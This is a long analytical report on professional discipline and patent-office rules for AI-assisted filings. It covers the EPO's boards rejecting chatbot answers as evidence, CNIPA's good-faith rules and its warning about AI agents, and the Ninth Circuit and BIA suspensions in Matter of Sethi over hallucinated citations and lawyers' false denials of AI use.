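The guidelines set no penalties. A complaint against a member goes first to epi's Disciplinary Committee, which can issue a warning or a reprimand and can refer serious cases to a disciplinary board at the EPO. That board can also impose a fine or remove the attorney from the list. Both bodies would judge under the disciplinary regulation whether the attorney had worked conscientiously, and could use the guidelines to decide what that requires. The Professional Conduct Committee's opinions do not bind them.

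Not everyone who files is covered. Some lawyers may represent clients before the EPO because they are qualified to do so in a member country, and they answer to their national bars instead. An inventor who lives in a member country may file without a representative.

### Chatbot answers as evidence

The Boards of Appeal have dealt with AI output mainly when a party openly offered it as evidence. In decision T 1193/23, the machine maker Rieter defended a patent on safely starting and stopping the rotor of a spinning machine. Its competitor Saurer argued that earlier technology already covered the invention. Rieter replied that the claim, properly read, was different, and relied on ChatGPT's answers about what the disputed terms meant.

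In 2025, the board rejected Rieter's use of ChatGPT's answers to support its reading of a patent claim. A claim means what the "skilled person", an imaginary specialist in the relevant field, would understand it to mean, and a chatbot is not such a person. The board revoked the patent, according to Hogan Lovells' *ChatGPT is not a proxy for the skilled person*. Rieter might have lost without ChatGPT too, since the answers only failed to help its case.

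A different board reasoned in much the same way in T 0206/22. GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* sets out the weaknesses the boards identified:

- The user does not know what the chatbot's training data contained.
- The answer can change with the context and wording of the question.
- The chatbot may draw on documents published after the priority date, the date on which the EPO judges whether the invention was new.

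Better prompting would help with the second problem. IPKat's *An LLM is not (yet) a person skilled in the art* suggests that a party could give the model the EPO's definition of the skilled person and name the technical field. The board had noted that Rieter did not submit its prompts. IPKat considers the main obstacle to be that users cannot normally limit a model's answers to what was known by a certain date.

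The date will become less of a problem for newer patents. Rieter's patent is older than ChatGPT, so no version of ChatGPT could have reflected only what specialists knew at the time. For an invention first filed in late 2026, a party could keep a downloadable model from early 2026 and question it offline years later. The other weaknesses would remain, and the opponent could get a more favorable answer from the same model by changing the question slightly.

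Some attorneys object to using a language model to test obviousness at all. The EPO tests obviousness by taking the closest earlier technology, defining the technical problem that the invention solves compared with it, and asking whether the skilled person would have found the solution. *Generative AI and the problem solution approach*, an article in epi's journal, epi Information, argues that putting this problem to a language model confuses a legal fiction, the skilled person, with an experiment on a real tool. Parties already use real textbooks and experts to show what the skilled person knew, which weakens this argument. The better reason to prefer an expert is that the opponent can question her about where her knowledge came from and when she acquired it.

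In T 0535/21, a party offered an answer from Microsoft Copilot about whether a microcontroller is more secure than a microprocessor. The board accepted that the answer might well be correct, but held that it was not suitable evidence in itself and that independent sources would have to confirm it. Copilot had displayed a warning that AI-generated statements can be wrong.

This gives attorneys a more useful instruction than section 5 does. If a chatbot gives a helpful answer, the attorney should find the textbook or article that supports it and file that, which also means the answer has been checked. None of the three decisions punished anyone, and no party had concealed that the material came from AI.

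### The office's own AI

EPO examiners use AI to classify applications, translate documents, search for prior art and prepare papers. One tool proposes search terms, such as variants of "edge" and "border", as the EPO (2025) showed in a slide presentation. epi Information's *Searching for prior art in the age of AI* described a pilot planned for early 2026 in which AI would write first drafts of examiners' letters to applicants. By May 2026, the office was presenting tools to help with drafting and legal questions, according to Digital Watch's *European Patent Office expands AI use in patent examination*.

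Under the EPO's policy, people make the final decisions and the office remains responsible for them. Many of its staff think this is not enough. An open letter published by the campaign site Techrights (2025) reports that staff passed a resolution on the AI policy by 638 votes to 32, with 23 abstentions. The staff argued that if nobody systematically reviews the intermediate steps, AI shapes the final decision and people lose control of it. The EPO Staff Committee has also criticised a 90% target for classification without human work.

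The staff's argument is strongest for search. Suppose the tool suggests searching for "anti-corrosion coating" but not "marine paint", and the one article that would defeat the chemist's claim is about ship paint. An examiner could read every result carefully and still grant a patent that the office should have refused. The office is formally responsible for that decision, but the examiner could not have noticed the mistake without running a separate search. Classification errors seem less serious, since an examiner who receives an application in the wrong field will probably notice.

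The EPO's most developed use of AI is in drafting the minutes of oral proceedings, the hearings at which parties argue before examiners. Under the *Notice of the European Patent Office dated 7 April 2025* (2025), the office began a pilot that May in which it recorded entire videoconference hearings and used AI to help draft the minutes. Examiners remain fully responsible for the minutes, and two of them must still authenticate the text. J Kemp's *EPO to use AI to prepare minutes* reports that the office has since extended the practice to all examination and opposition hearings. One AI tool produces a transcript, and the examiners use another to turn it into minutes.

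The examiners attended the hearing and can compare the draft with what they remember. This is a better arrangement than the one in *Mitchell*, where the second AI may never have seen the source.

The parties are worse off, because they may not record the hearing, the office does not give them its recording, and it deletes the recording and transcript once it issues the minutes. If the minutes wrongly state that the chemist gave up one of her claims, she can ask for a correction, but the office will have deleted the best evidence of the error by the time she reads it. The EPO classes the recordings as preparatory documents, much like an examiner's handwritten notes, which parties never saw either. That explains why it withholds the recordings, but not why it deletes them so soon. The office could solve most of the problem by keeping each recording until the deadline for disputing the minutes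 has passed. Mathys & Squire's *European Patent Office previews the 2026 Guidelines for Examination* (2026) advises parties to take their own detailed notes and to check the office's letters for AI errors.

In the 2025 consultation, a user pointed out that section 5 describes the responsibility of applicants and of the office in different words, and suggested stating plainly that the office is responsible for its communications too. The EPO declined, replying that the section already covered the substance and that the office's published AI policy should remove any concerns. It agreed only to add a link to the policy.

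The same consultation included a complaint about a January 2025 search opinion that cited a section of the Guidelines that had moved in 2012, though there is no sign that AI was involved. The user who complained asked the EPO to check every such citation before sending a letter. The EPO promised to consider ways to make examiners more aware of the current text, and pointed users to its feedback, complaints and ombuds services. An applicant who receives a letter with a false citation can also respond to it, or appeal if the application is refused, but she usually pays her own attorney for the extra work.

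### Is one sentence enough?

Many attorneys are content with the EPO's rule. Boult's *Updates to EPO guidelines relating to artificial intelligence* called it a welcome clarification. The rule is short and covers any tool, so it avoids the disputes over definitions and certificates that critics of the Fifth Circuit's proposal feared. Attorneys who want more detail can consult epi.

Holding filers responsible for AI-assisted text works well on its own when they suffer from the errors. If an AI tool drafts a claim that is too narrow, the applicant ends up with a weak patent, so she has every reason to read the draft carefully. Murgitroyd's *EPO guidelines for examination* describes the rule as putting the burden of accuracy on the applicant, which is true for errors like this one.

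The rule works badly when the error helps the filer. An invented test result may win a chemist a patent she should not have, which restricts her competitors until one of them pays for an opposition. In the United States, the duty of reasonable inquiry covers that error even if no competitor challenges the patent. At the EPO, an applicant who never checked the result against the laboratory notebook has broken no clear rule, and the attorney who filed it has broken one only if a disciplinary body decides the work was not conscientious.

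The EPO could not impose a binding duty to check AI-assisted text through the Guidelines, because that would require a change to the EPC or its regulations. It could still tell filers what careful checking involves. An inventor who drafts an application with a chatbot and no attorney should be told to compare every test result with her own records, open every publication the tool cites, and make sure each claim describes something she invented. The American guidance on AI-assisted filings is not law either, but it does tell inventors without attorneys to review and verify the draft before signing.

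## China's patent office and the duty of good faith

Chinese patent law, unlike the European Patent Convention, expressly requires applicants to act in good faith. The China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), the country's patent office, enforces this duty mainly against people who file worthless applications in bulk. It investigated 597,000 irregular applications in 2024, roughly a tenth of all patent filings, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025).

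Many of these applicants never wanted to protect an invention. Local governments subsidized patents for years, and in 2021 CNIPA told them to phase out the payments by 2025. Patents still help companies qualify for a lower tax rate, and universities and hospitals have counted them when judging staff. A patent can therefore be worth having even if nobody uses it, and a chatbot that writes a plausible application in minutes makes it cheaper to get.

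### The duty in the law and its regulations

Article 20 of China's Patent Law, added in 2020, requires good faith in applying for patents and in exercising patent rights. It also forbids owners to abuse their patents in ways that harm the public or other people's lawful rights.

The law's Implementing Regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, amended in Order No. 769 (2023), set the fines. Under Article 11, in force since January 20, 2024, every application must be based on genuine inventive activity, and applicants may not falsify anything. Under Article 100, local enforcement authorities can warn an applicant who breaks this rule and impose a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. National Law Review's *Translation of China's Amended Implementing Regulations of the Patent Law* (2024) provides the regulations in Chinese and English.

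Ye (2025), in *The application of the principle of good faith*, explains that a breach of Article 11 is now also a ground for refusing an application and for invalidating a granted patent. (Ye and other translators call it "Rule 11", but it is unrelated to the American Rule 11.) If the chemist with the steel coating obtained a Chinese patent that included the invented 1,000-hour test result, a competitor could attack the patent because the result is false. In Europe, the competitor would have to show that the false result left a claim obvious or unworkable, and in the United States it would have to prove that someone intended to deceive the office. Article 11 does not mention intent, but its Chinese wording for falsification suggests deliberate trickery, so a chemist who missed her AI tool's mistake could plausibly argue that she did not breach it.

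The Chinese duty to volunteer harmful facts is narrower. Article 36 of the Patent Law requires applicants to submit reference materials about the invention when they ask for a full examination, but it penalises only those who ignore a request for a foreign patent office's search or examination results. If the chemist did not disclose that she had sold coated steel three years earlier, she would probably not breach Article 11 either, because her invention is real and she falsified nothing.

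The American duty of disclosure exists because an examiner may miss a decisive fact about a real invention, whereas Article 11 is mostly a response to applications with no real invention behind them.

### Eight forms of abnormal filing

CNIPA set out what it treats as abnormal in Order No. 77, *规范申请专利行为的规定* (CNIPA, 2023), whose title means roughly "Provisions on Regulating Patent Application Conduct". It took effect on the same day as the amended regulations. Article 3 lists eight forms:

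| Abnormal filing | Can a single application be enough? |
|---|---|
| Several applications with clearly identical content, or that merely recombine features of different inventions | No |
| Inventing, forging or altering the invention, experimental data or technical effects; or copying, trivially changing or patching together existing technology or designs | Yes |
| Content generated mainly at random by computer technology or similar means | Yes |
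| An invention that clearly defies technical or design sense, makes things worse, piles up features or needlessly narrows its own protection | Yes |
| Several applications from someone who does no actual research and cannot reasonably explain them | No |
| Several applications linked to one organisation, person or address but maliciously spread across filers, dates or places | No |
| Transferring or acquiring the right to a patent application for improper purposes, or falsely changing the named inventor | Yes |
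| Other bad-faith conduct that disrupts the patent system | Unclear |

The ban on needless narrowing addresses applicants who only want a certificate. They can add pointless details, such as the colour of the screws, until no earlier publication matches the claim exactly. The ban applies even though a narrow patent harms competitors less than a broad one.

The clause on computer-generated content is older than ChatGPT and has become broader. CNIPA's 2017 rules covered filing several applications with randomly generated product shapes, patterns or colours. The 2021 measures extended this to the content of any invention but still required several applications. Order No. 77 dropped that requirement, so one application can now be enough. CNIPA had already made the same change to the clause on fabricated data in 2021.

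The computer clause probably does not cover an ordinary AI-drafted application. If the chemist developed the coating and a chatbot wrote the description, the invention came from her and only the wording came from the software. The graphene layer that the tool added on its own is a harder case, but it is one claim among several, and the clause applies only when the content is "mainly" random. A person who asks a chatbot for 200 inventions and files them all is much closer to what CNIPA had in mind. Arguing that a language model's output is not random, since the model draws on patterns in existing text, would be a poor defence, because CNIPA could call the same applications patched-together existing technology.

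The clause on invented data fits the chemist's false test result better. It covers technical effects as well as measurements, so claiming without any basis that the coating "doubles the life of the steel" could also breach it.

### What happens to a suspect application

CNIPA can act on a suspicion at almost any stage, from the first formal check to an appeal against refusal. It may also act on a tip. It can set up a special team or authorise an examiner to open a special examination.

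CNIPA then sends the applicant a notice with a deadline. She can respond with an explanation and evidence, or withdraw the application. If she misses the deadline without a good reason, CNIPA treats the application as withdrawn.

If CNIPA still considers the filing abnormal after the applicant replies, it must refuse the application. The applicant can ask CNIPA to re-examine the refusal and, if that fails, go to court.

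The chemist's obvious evidence would be her laboratory notebook, which shows that the test ended at 300 hours. To defend the application, she would have to compare it with her records, perhaps for the first time. The procedure can therefore force the kind of check that American rules require before filing, but only after CNIPA becomes suspicious.

Withdrawal costs a bulk filer almost nothing. It costs the chemist her filing date.

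Apart from any fine, CNIPA can use several measures that remove the reason for filing:

- It can deny the applicant reduced fees and reclaim past reductions. A serious offender, such as someone who files abnormally several times within five years, loses the reduction on every application from that period.
- It can withhold subsidies and awards for the filings, and reclaim those already paid.
- It can publish the case and enter it on the national credit platform, which other government bodies consult.
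- It can leave the applications out of its official filing statistics.

The last measure targets local officials as much as applicants, because a city that wants to report more patents gains nothing from filings that CNIPA will not count. Serious offenders can also go on a public list of severely dishonest businesses, and CNIPA must refer suspected crimes for prosecution.

Order No. 77 also forbids filing abnormal applications abroad, where Chinese applicants' filings have caused similar trouble. The US patent office ended roughly 3,100 applications, many of them from Chinese applicants, because of one agent's false signature.

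### Agencies and the people who sign

In China, a patent agency needs a licence, and each of its patent agents needs a qualification certificate. Under Order No. 77, nobody may file abnormal applications for others, or encourage or help others to file them. For violations, the Patent Agency Regulations let authorities fine an agency up to 100,000 yuan and an agent up to 50,000. In serious cases, CNIPA can stop them from taking new work for six to twelve months or end their right to practise.

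A case from Anhui province shows what CNIPA usually punishes. A man named Xu bought stolen personal data, used it to register accounts in CNIPA's filing system and sold the accounts. A court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison in May 2025. CNIPA then found that an agency in Hefei had submitted 107 applications with fabricated applicants for intermediaries who had bought from Xu. The agency's executive partner and an earlier partner had registered their qualifications there without working there full-time. A third agent had neither drafted nor reviewed any of the applications filed in his name. In December 2025, CNIPA revoked the agency's licence and put it on the list of severely dishonest businesses for three years, although it can ask to be removed after one year. China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Revokes Four Chinese Patent Firms' Licenses for Fabricating Applicants* (2026), which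 translates the decision, reports that three other agencies lost their licences on similar grounds.

The decision also lists 53 applications filed in those three people's names that were withdrawn after CNIPA provisionally found them irregular. Withdrawing a suspect application therefore does not clear the agency that filed it.

CNIPA, the police ministry and the market regulator launched a joint campaign against such agencies in November 2025, and in April 2026 they extended it through the year. Under their plan, translated in China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Announces 2026 to be "Year of Rectification"* (2026), local authorities are to enforce agents' responsibility for what they sign. Officials are to compare signature records, monitor each agent's caseload and fields of expertise, and punish both the agency and the individual when large numbers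 of bad-faith applications are found. The plan does not mention AI drafting.

CNIPA penalised 256 agencies and practitioners for serious violations in 2025, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Progress of Building a Rule-of-Law Government* (2026). The same translation reports that CNIPA revoked the licences of 180 agencies and cancelled the registrations of 8,755 patent agents. The headline calls these agents "disbarred", which is probably wrong for most of them. CNIPA's own newspaper counted only 108 agencies and 47 agents who had lost their qualifications as a penalty between the start of 2025 and mid-October 2026, in 中国知识产权报's *重拳出击！坚决斩断专利造假黑灰产业链* (2026). The larger numbers probably include many firms and agents whom CNIPA removed from the register because they no longer met the conditions for practising.

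Lighter penalties are common too. In October 2026, 11 agencies and 22 agents were publicly condemned (中国知识产权报, *11家专利代理机构和22名专利代理师被公开谴责！*, 2026). Another agency had to pay nearly 250,000 yuan in fines and confiscated income for conduct that included advertising guaranteed success (中国知识产权报, *罚没款项近25万元！一专利代理机构存在虚假宣传"包过"等行为被罚*, 2026).

Individual agents can also be disciplined for the quality of their work. In May 2026 Beijing's intellectual property office warned an agent named Feng under a rule on poor work that harms clients, third parties or the public. The notice does not describe the work. The rule could apply to an agent who files a chatbot's invented test result for a client with a real invention, so it is a closer parallel to the American discipline of Brian Mitchell than anything in the Anhui decision.

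None of these decisions mentions AI drafting, but that is only weak evidence that AI played no part in the filings. An authority that can prove that identities were stolen does not need to find out who or what wrote the text.

### The 2026 Examination Guidelines

CNIPA revised its manual for examiners through Order No. 84 (2025), in force since January 1, 2026. The new text also applies to applications already pending on that date, according to a slide presentation by the Beijing firm Sanyou (2026).

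Inventors must be natural persons, and an application may not name an AI system as an inventor, but the earlier text already contained both rules. The more practical change is that applicants must now give true identity details for every inventor. According to Sanyou's slides, Chinese inventors listed second or later previously did not have to provide these details, and a foreigner listed first still does not. An agency that sells places on the inventor list, or makes up names to fill it, now needs a real identity number for each Chinese name.

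Examiners normally don't investigate whether the named inventors made a creative contribution unless there is evidence that they didn't. The chemist who keeps the graphene claim would therefore probably face no questions in China, much as in the United States.

Agencies must verify the identity and contact details of the applicants they represent. The Hefei agency could not have met this requirement, because its applicants did not exist. The requirement does not cover the invention, so an agency can verify a chemist's identity and contact details and still file a test result that nobody obtained.

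CNIPA will also reject a request to invalidate a patent if the request does not reflect the petitioner's true intention. Chinese law lets anyone request invalidation, so a company can attack a rival's patent through someone else and stay anonymous. The new rule clearly covers requests filed in a person's name without their permission. It is less clear how the rule treats people who agreed to lend their names, because they did intend to make the request, though for somebody else's benefit.

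The part of Order No. 84 that comes closest to a check on individual texts is its examples for AI inventions. In one, an application claims a method of predicting cancer from blood tests and photographs of faces. It does not identify which of dozens of blood measurements matter, and it offers no data showing that the method is better than existing tests or even guessing. CNIPA concludes that the application does not disclose enough to support a patent. An examiner who follows this example will catch an AI-written application that makes large claims without data. If the AI tool also invents the data, the application looks more complete and is harder to refuse.

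### CNIPA's warning about AI agents

On March 31, 2026, CNIPA warned about drafting patent applications with OpenClaw and similar AI agent tools. Chinese state television reported the warning the next day (王, 2026, *使用OpenClaw等智能体撰写专利申请文件或诱发多重风险*), and China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Warns Against Using AI Agents Including OpenClaw in Drafting Patent Application* (2026) translated it.

CNIPA described three risks. A badly secured AI agent could leak the invention, which might then lose its novelty or end up in someone else's application. Hallucinations could make the application contradictory or unclear, so the applicant gets no protection. Applications that an agent makes up, or pieces together from other material, count as bad-faith filings.

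The penalties for bad-faith filing apply only once the applications reach "a certain number", which CNIPA did not specify. Applicants then face warnings and fines, and agencies and agents can lose the right to practise. An applicant who files one careless application would probably not be fined, but would probably still lose the patent, because Article 11 has no minimum number.

CNIPA told patent agencies to be highly alert to the risks of AI agents and not to use them for dishonest applications, a narrower warning than China IP Law Update's headline suggests. It did not ban AI drafting or require anyone to disclose it to the office. It advised clients to ask whether their agency uses such tools, and to complain and seek compensation if unauthorised use leads to a leak or a bad-faith filing. CNIPA therefore expects the client to raise the subject, though an inventor using a patent agent for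 the first time may not think to ask. The European attorneys' institute, epi, puts that burden on the attorney.

CNIPA treats hallucinations mainly as a danger to the applicant's own patent, so its warning has the same gap as the EPO's rule when an error helps the filer. Unlike the American guidance, the warning includes no instruction to review and verify a draft.

CNIPA has been firmer about chatbot answers that applicants openly rely on. MLex's *China rejects AI-backed inventive-step arguments in patent prosecution* (August 2026) reported that CNIPA had rejected an application in which the applicant used a chatbot's response to argue that the invention was not obvious. The European Boards of Appeal have been similarly distrustful of such answers.

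### Checking texts or screening patterns

Most of the Chinese system consists of checks for suspicious patterns, which officials can run without reading an application. Under the 2026 plan, officials compare company registrations with social security records and watch for unusual fee payments, transfers and changes of inventor. Shanghai's plan for the campaign (2026) adds database cross-checks to flag agents whose practice looks abnormal, and monitoring of online advertisements offering to rent out an agent's qualification or a place as a named inventor.

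An alternative is hard to see with this many applications. Spending half an hour on each of the 597,000 irregular applications from 2024 would take about 150 years of full-time work, and half an hour is not enough to find out whether a laboratory ran a test.

Pattern screening also works better against generative AI than reading the applications does, because a chatbot can describe one invention in fifty different ways but can't as easily supply fifty real inventors or a believable history of research. Caseloads are still informative too. An agent who signs 1,500 applications a year signs about six every working day. Before AI, that suggested that somebody else was writing them. An agent with good software could now draft six a day but could not compare each one with an inventor's records, so a caseload that large still suggests that nobody is checking the applications.

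The screening is unlikely to catch errors from an agent who has 60 real clients a year but never checks their lab notebooks. Order No. 77 covers the chemist's false figure of 1,000 hours, but that figure could pass every identity and caseload check, and an examiner might notice it only if it looked implausible.

Screening can also catch honest applicants. A small company that uses AI to draft twelve real variations of a coating in a month may look as if it is recombining features to file more applications. It can explain itself, but only with evidence, and a company with poor records may decide to withdraw. The 2026 plan asks universities and other institutions to keep research records, evaluate inventions before filing and investigate applications unrelated to the inventor's field, which could help them avoid this problem. Of the campaign's measures, these internal reviews are the most likely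 to lead someone to compare an application's text with the work behind it.

It is too early to tell how much the campaign has achieved. Patent grants for inventions fell by about 7% in 2025, and those for utility models, a lesser kind of patent with lighter examination, fell by 27%, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026). Because utility models are cheaper, one would expect them to fall more steeply if bulk filers were giving up, but the end of subsidies and stricter examination could have had the same effect. The joint campaign began only in November 2025, so it can have caused little of that year's decline. By March 2026 it had produced more than 170 penalties for conduct such as forging applicants and renting out qualifications, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA March 2026 Press Conference* (2026).

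CNIPA could do more about individual errors without reading every file. It already holds agents responsible for their signatures, and it could specify that this responsibility includes comparing each reported result with the inventor's records. An agent who skipped the comparison would then be breaking a clear rule, even if no one noticed a pattern.

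## Matter of Sethi and AI-written immigration briefs

Unlicensed law graduates at a California law firm wrote the legal arguments in immigration appeals, and a lawyer signed them without reading the cited cases, some of which did not exist. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two of the firm's lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, for six months. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges, then suspended Sethi from immigration practice nationwide. China's patent office punishes a similar practice, in which agents lend their names to work they have not reviewed.

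### The briefs

The clients were three members of a family from India who had applied for asylum. An immigration judge denied their claims, largely because he or she did not find their account credible, and the Board dismissed their appeal. They asked the Ninth Circuit to review that decision.

Only Sethi's name appeared on their briefs. According to the court's disciplinary order, *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the opening brief cited two decisions that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them. This time the government's lawyers did not mention the fake cases in their answering brief, and Rounds noticed them while preparing for oral argument.

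The judges later found more invented cases in two other briefs that Sethi had filed. One of those briefs cited "Eduardo" again, with the same volume and page number. A chatbot may have invented the same citation twice, or a writer may have copied it from one brief into another. If a writer copied it, a single fake citation could keep spreading through a firm's work even if no one used the chatbot again.

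A lawyer at the firm prepared the facts for each brief, and the law graduates wrote the legal arguments and found the authorities. Sethi and Rounds admitted that they did not normally "vet" the citations. The firm banned AI and told the writers to check their own work. Sethi and Rounds eventually conceded that a writer had probably used AI despite the ban, and they hired a licensed attorney to read all future briefs.

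### The failure to check

In the judges' view, a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, whether the mistake came from software or a person. They did not punish anyone for using AI. Rule 11 covers only the trial courts, so they relied on appellate rules that require a signature and real authority for each argument, and on California's conduct rules about competence, diligence and unwarranted claims. They did not ask whether Sethi had filed the briefs in bad faith, a question Judge Castel had to consider in *Mata*.

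A December 2025 committee note to the court's rules explains that a signature attests that the signer has reviewed the filing and is responsible for its accuracy. The judges took this to mean that the signer must read every cited authority, not just confirm that the cases exist and are roughly on topic.

The judges were at least as worried about citations to real cases that do not support the point as about invented cases, because a quick search will not expose the mismatch. The order cites 2024 tests in which two AI research tools sold to lawyers hallucinated in 17% and 33% of their answers, including answers that miscited real cases. The judges acknowledged that newer tools may do better.

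Sethi and Rounds argued that the points at issue were minor and that real cases supported those points. The judges replied that finding them was Sethi's job. The firm's ban on AI didn't help him, just as a similar ban had not helped two of the signers in *Lexos*. The judges also suspected that the firm's system broke the rules on supervising non-lawyers.

### The false explanations

After Rounds found the fake cases, Sethi filed a motion that called them "typographical errors" and asked to replace "Eduardo v. Garland" with *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*. The replacements are real cases, but they appear in different volumes from the fake ones, *Lai* dates from a different year, and neither supported what the brief claimed. Sethi also asked to change one of the sentences that cited "Lay", apparently because *Lai* never mentions affidavits.

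Rounds argued the appeal in October 2025, and the judges asked him where the errors had come from. He told them three times that AI had not been used. Less than two minutes after his first denial, he conceded that AI use was "possible".

California's candor rule, like Model Rule 3.3, requires actual knowledge. The judges inferred from the circumstances that both men knew the errors were not typing mistakes. A typing mistake would not change *Udo* to "Eduardo" and also change the volume and page, and the lawyers knew that no licensed lawyer had read the cases. The judges also inferred that they had picked the nearest real names to hide what had happened.

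That last inference is the most open to dispute. A lawyer who trusts his staff might honestly assume that a garbled citation was a slip and look for the closest match. But anyone who read *Udo* before offering it as a replacement would have seen that it did not fit. The finding about Rounds's denials is firmer because it holds even if he did not know that a writer had used AI. The judges wrote that "[c]andor requires admissions of uncertainty," and he had no basis for saying that nobody had used it.

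The lawyers' lies affected the penalty more than the faulty citations did. The judges wrote that a lesser sanction might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use in the first motion and apologised for not checking. The lawyers had found the errors before anyone complained, when an admission would have helped them most, but they did not make one then.

The judges suspended the lawyers, fined each of them $2,500 and referred the order to the State Bar of California. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also attach a sworn statement to each filing, disclosing whether anyone used generative AI, naming any tool used and certifying that the citations are real.

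The order also requires a lawyer correcting a hallucination to tell the court and the opponent immediately, describe the kind of error and say how it arose. Sethi fell short of this again in another case, where he replaced two fake citations with real ones and called the originals "errors". In the judges' view, replacing a citation does not withdraw the earlier claim that the fake case was real.

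The Ninth Circuit thus requires lawyers to disclose AI use only after it has gone wrong. This is more useful than a notice on every brief, because the judge learns that other citations from the same source may also be false.

### Other denials

Courts and tribunals have punished other lawyers severely for covering up AI use. An Ontario tribunal suspended a lawyer for six months for lying about ChatGPT, although she had no disciplinary record in a 30-year career (Mach, *‘Out of character’*, 2026). A federal judge in Alabama suspended a lawyer who had deleted his ChatGPT account to hide how he wrote a brief (Varona, *Ala. Atty Suspended Over 'Atrocious' Bid To Cover Up AI Use*, 2026). In November 2026, Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).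 She had also neglected clients and represented them incompetently, so her case is weaker evidence of the penalty she would have received for dishonesty alone.

Immigration lawyers who were honest have been treated much more leniently. In July 2025 a federal judge in a student visa case declined to sanction a lawyer for a nonexistent citation because her response was "candid and contrite", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Spares Attorney Sanctions For ChatGPT Use in F-1 Visa Suit* (2025). But he told her to inform another court of the episode if she made a similar error.

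Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief*, reports that a former chief immigration judge cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation. The Seventh Circuit found her denial of AI use plausible, so it did not treat the denial as misconduct and only admonished her. Judges in such cases have to guess how a fake case got into a brief, and they may more readily believe a lawyer with a good reputation.

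### How one suspension leads to another

Reciprocal discipline means one authority disciplines a lawyer because another already has, without retrying the misconduct. It stops a suspended lawyer from moving their practice to a different court. The lawyer can usually contest only a few points, on the theory that the first proceeding was the place to argue about the facts.

The immigration system applies it in two steps. The Board must immediately suspend a lawyer when it receives a petition with a certified record of a suspension by any federal court. It then decides on final discipline, starting from a presumption that it should follow the first court. Under the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Sheldon H. Kronegold* (2010), a lawyer can defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of one of three things:

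- The first proceeding denied the lawyer due process.
- The proof of misconduct was seriously deficient.
- Discipline would cause a grave injustice.

New York's rule has the first two defences, but its third is that the conduct would not be misconduct in New York. Anthony Matos had tried a similar argument there. In *Matter of Zareh*, a New York court held that none of the three defences applied to a lawyer whom a Texas federal court had disciplined over an unreviewed AI-drafted brief.

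The Ninth Circuit's suspension of Sethi took effect on June 13, 2026, and two days later disciplinary lawyers for the immigration courts and for the Department of Homeland Security asked the Board to act. The Board suspended him on July 1. On September 15 it made the suspension final, setting its length at six months from June 13, and on October 1 it republished the decision as a precedent. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *BIA and AG Precedents Since January 2025* notes that the Board, rather than the Attorney General, chose to publish it.

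The charge against Sethi rested on the findings of a court that had just ruled for his clients and against the government. This weakens any suspicion that Homeland Security, whose lawyers oppose his clients in immigration court, took part in the prosecution to remove an opponent. That suspicion has some basis, since *I'm Sorry, I Just Hallucinated!*, by the immigration charity network CLINIC, described a federal push to prioritize disciplining immigration practitioners.

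### Why the Board rejected Sethi's arguments

Sethi asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to lift the immediate suspension, arguing that he posed no undue risk to the public, that he had made extensive changes at his firm, and that a suspension would hurt his clients (*Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, 2026). As a lighter remedy, he proposed disclosing AI use or verifying his filings.

The Board answered that a lesser sanction would not be enough, given the Ninth Circuit's findings. The proposal's obvious weakness was that the Ninth Circuit had already imposed disclosure and certification on Sethi in addition to suspending him. Such requirements also depend on the signer's honesty. Review by an outside lawyer would have better addressed that problem, but would have left the conduct in court unpunished.

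The Board also relied on the definition of "attorney" in immigration regulations, which excludes anyone under an order suspending or restricting their practice. The Ninth Circuit's order applied only in that court and did not by itself affect Sethi's California licence, but he did not meet the definition while the order stood. The Board said it could reconsider if he won a stay. It had applied the same definition earlier in 2026 in *Matter of Jones*, where a lawyer's good standing in one jurisdiction did not make up for a restriction in another.

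Sethi's best argument was that the evidence did not show he had knowingly misled the Ninth Circuit. He asked for a hearing on this, and the Board held that he had not overcome the presumption. His knowledge was open to dispute because the Ninth Circuit had inferred it from documents and a recording of the oral argument, but he and Rounds had waived an evidentiary hearing there by not requesting one. In *Matter of Rosenberg* (2009), the Board thought a lawyer was unlikely to overcome the presumption because he had not objected to the Ninth Circuit's findings when he could. Sethi had at least contested the findings against him in writing.

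The precedent confirms only that a suspension over AI hallucinations and false statements about them carries over to immigration practice. It gives no guidance on how immigration lawyers should check a brief.

### The immigration courts' AI policy

The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), the Justice Department agency that runs the immigration courts and the Board, issued its AI policy in August 2025. The policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in EOIR Proceedings* by acting director Owen (2025), neither bans generative AI nor requires anyone to disclose using it. Individual judges may adopt standing orders on AI if management approves. Lawyers should confirm the accuracy of citations and of anything else AI helped to research or draft.

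The memorandum warns that lawyers who file hallucinated material probably violate their professional obligations. One ground for discipline is offering false evidence "knowingly or with reckless disregard". Recklessness is easier to prove than the actual knowledge that Model Rule 3.3 requires, so this ground could apply to a lawyer who cited fake cases without reading them or learning that they were fake. But a precedent is not evidence in the ordinary sense, so the wording fits an invented report on conditions in an asylum seeker's home country much better than an invented court decision. For fake decisions, the rules on competence and on repeated use of boilerplate seem a safer basis for discipline.

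Owen told immigration judges to report suspected misuse of AI to EOIR's discipline programme and, where appropriate, to its anti-fraud programme. She also warned that they could be disciplined for misusing it themselves. An older EOIR policy already told the Board's members and staff to look for signs of incompetent representation in every case and to flag the file for disciplinary counsel. These instructions work only if someone checks the citations. EOIR has more cases than any other administrative court system in the federal government, and in *Lnu* even the government's lawyers on appeal had failed to point out two invented cases.

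### What a client can lose

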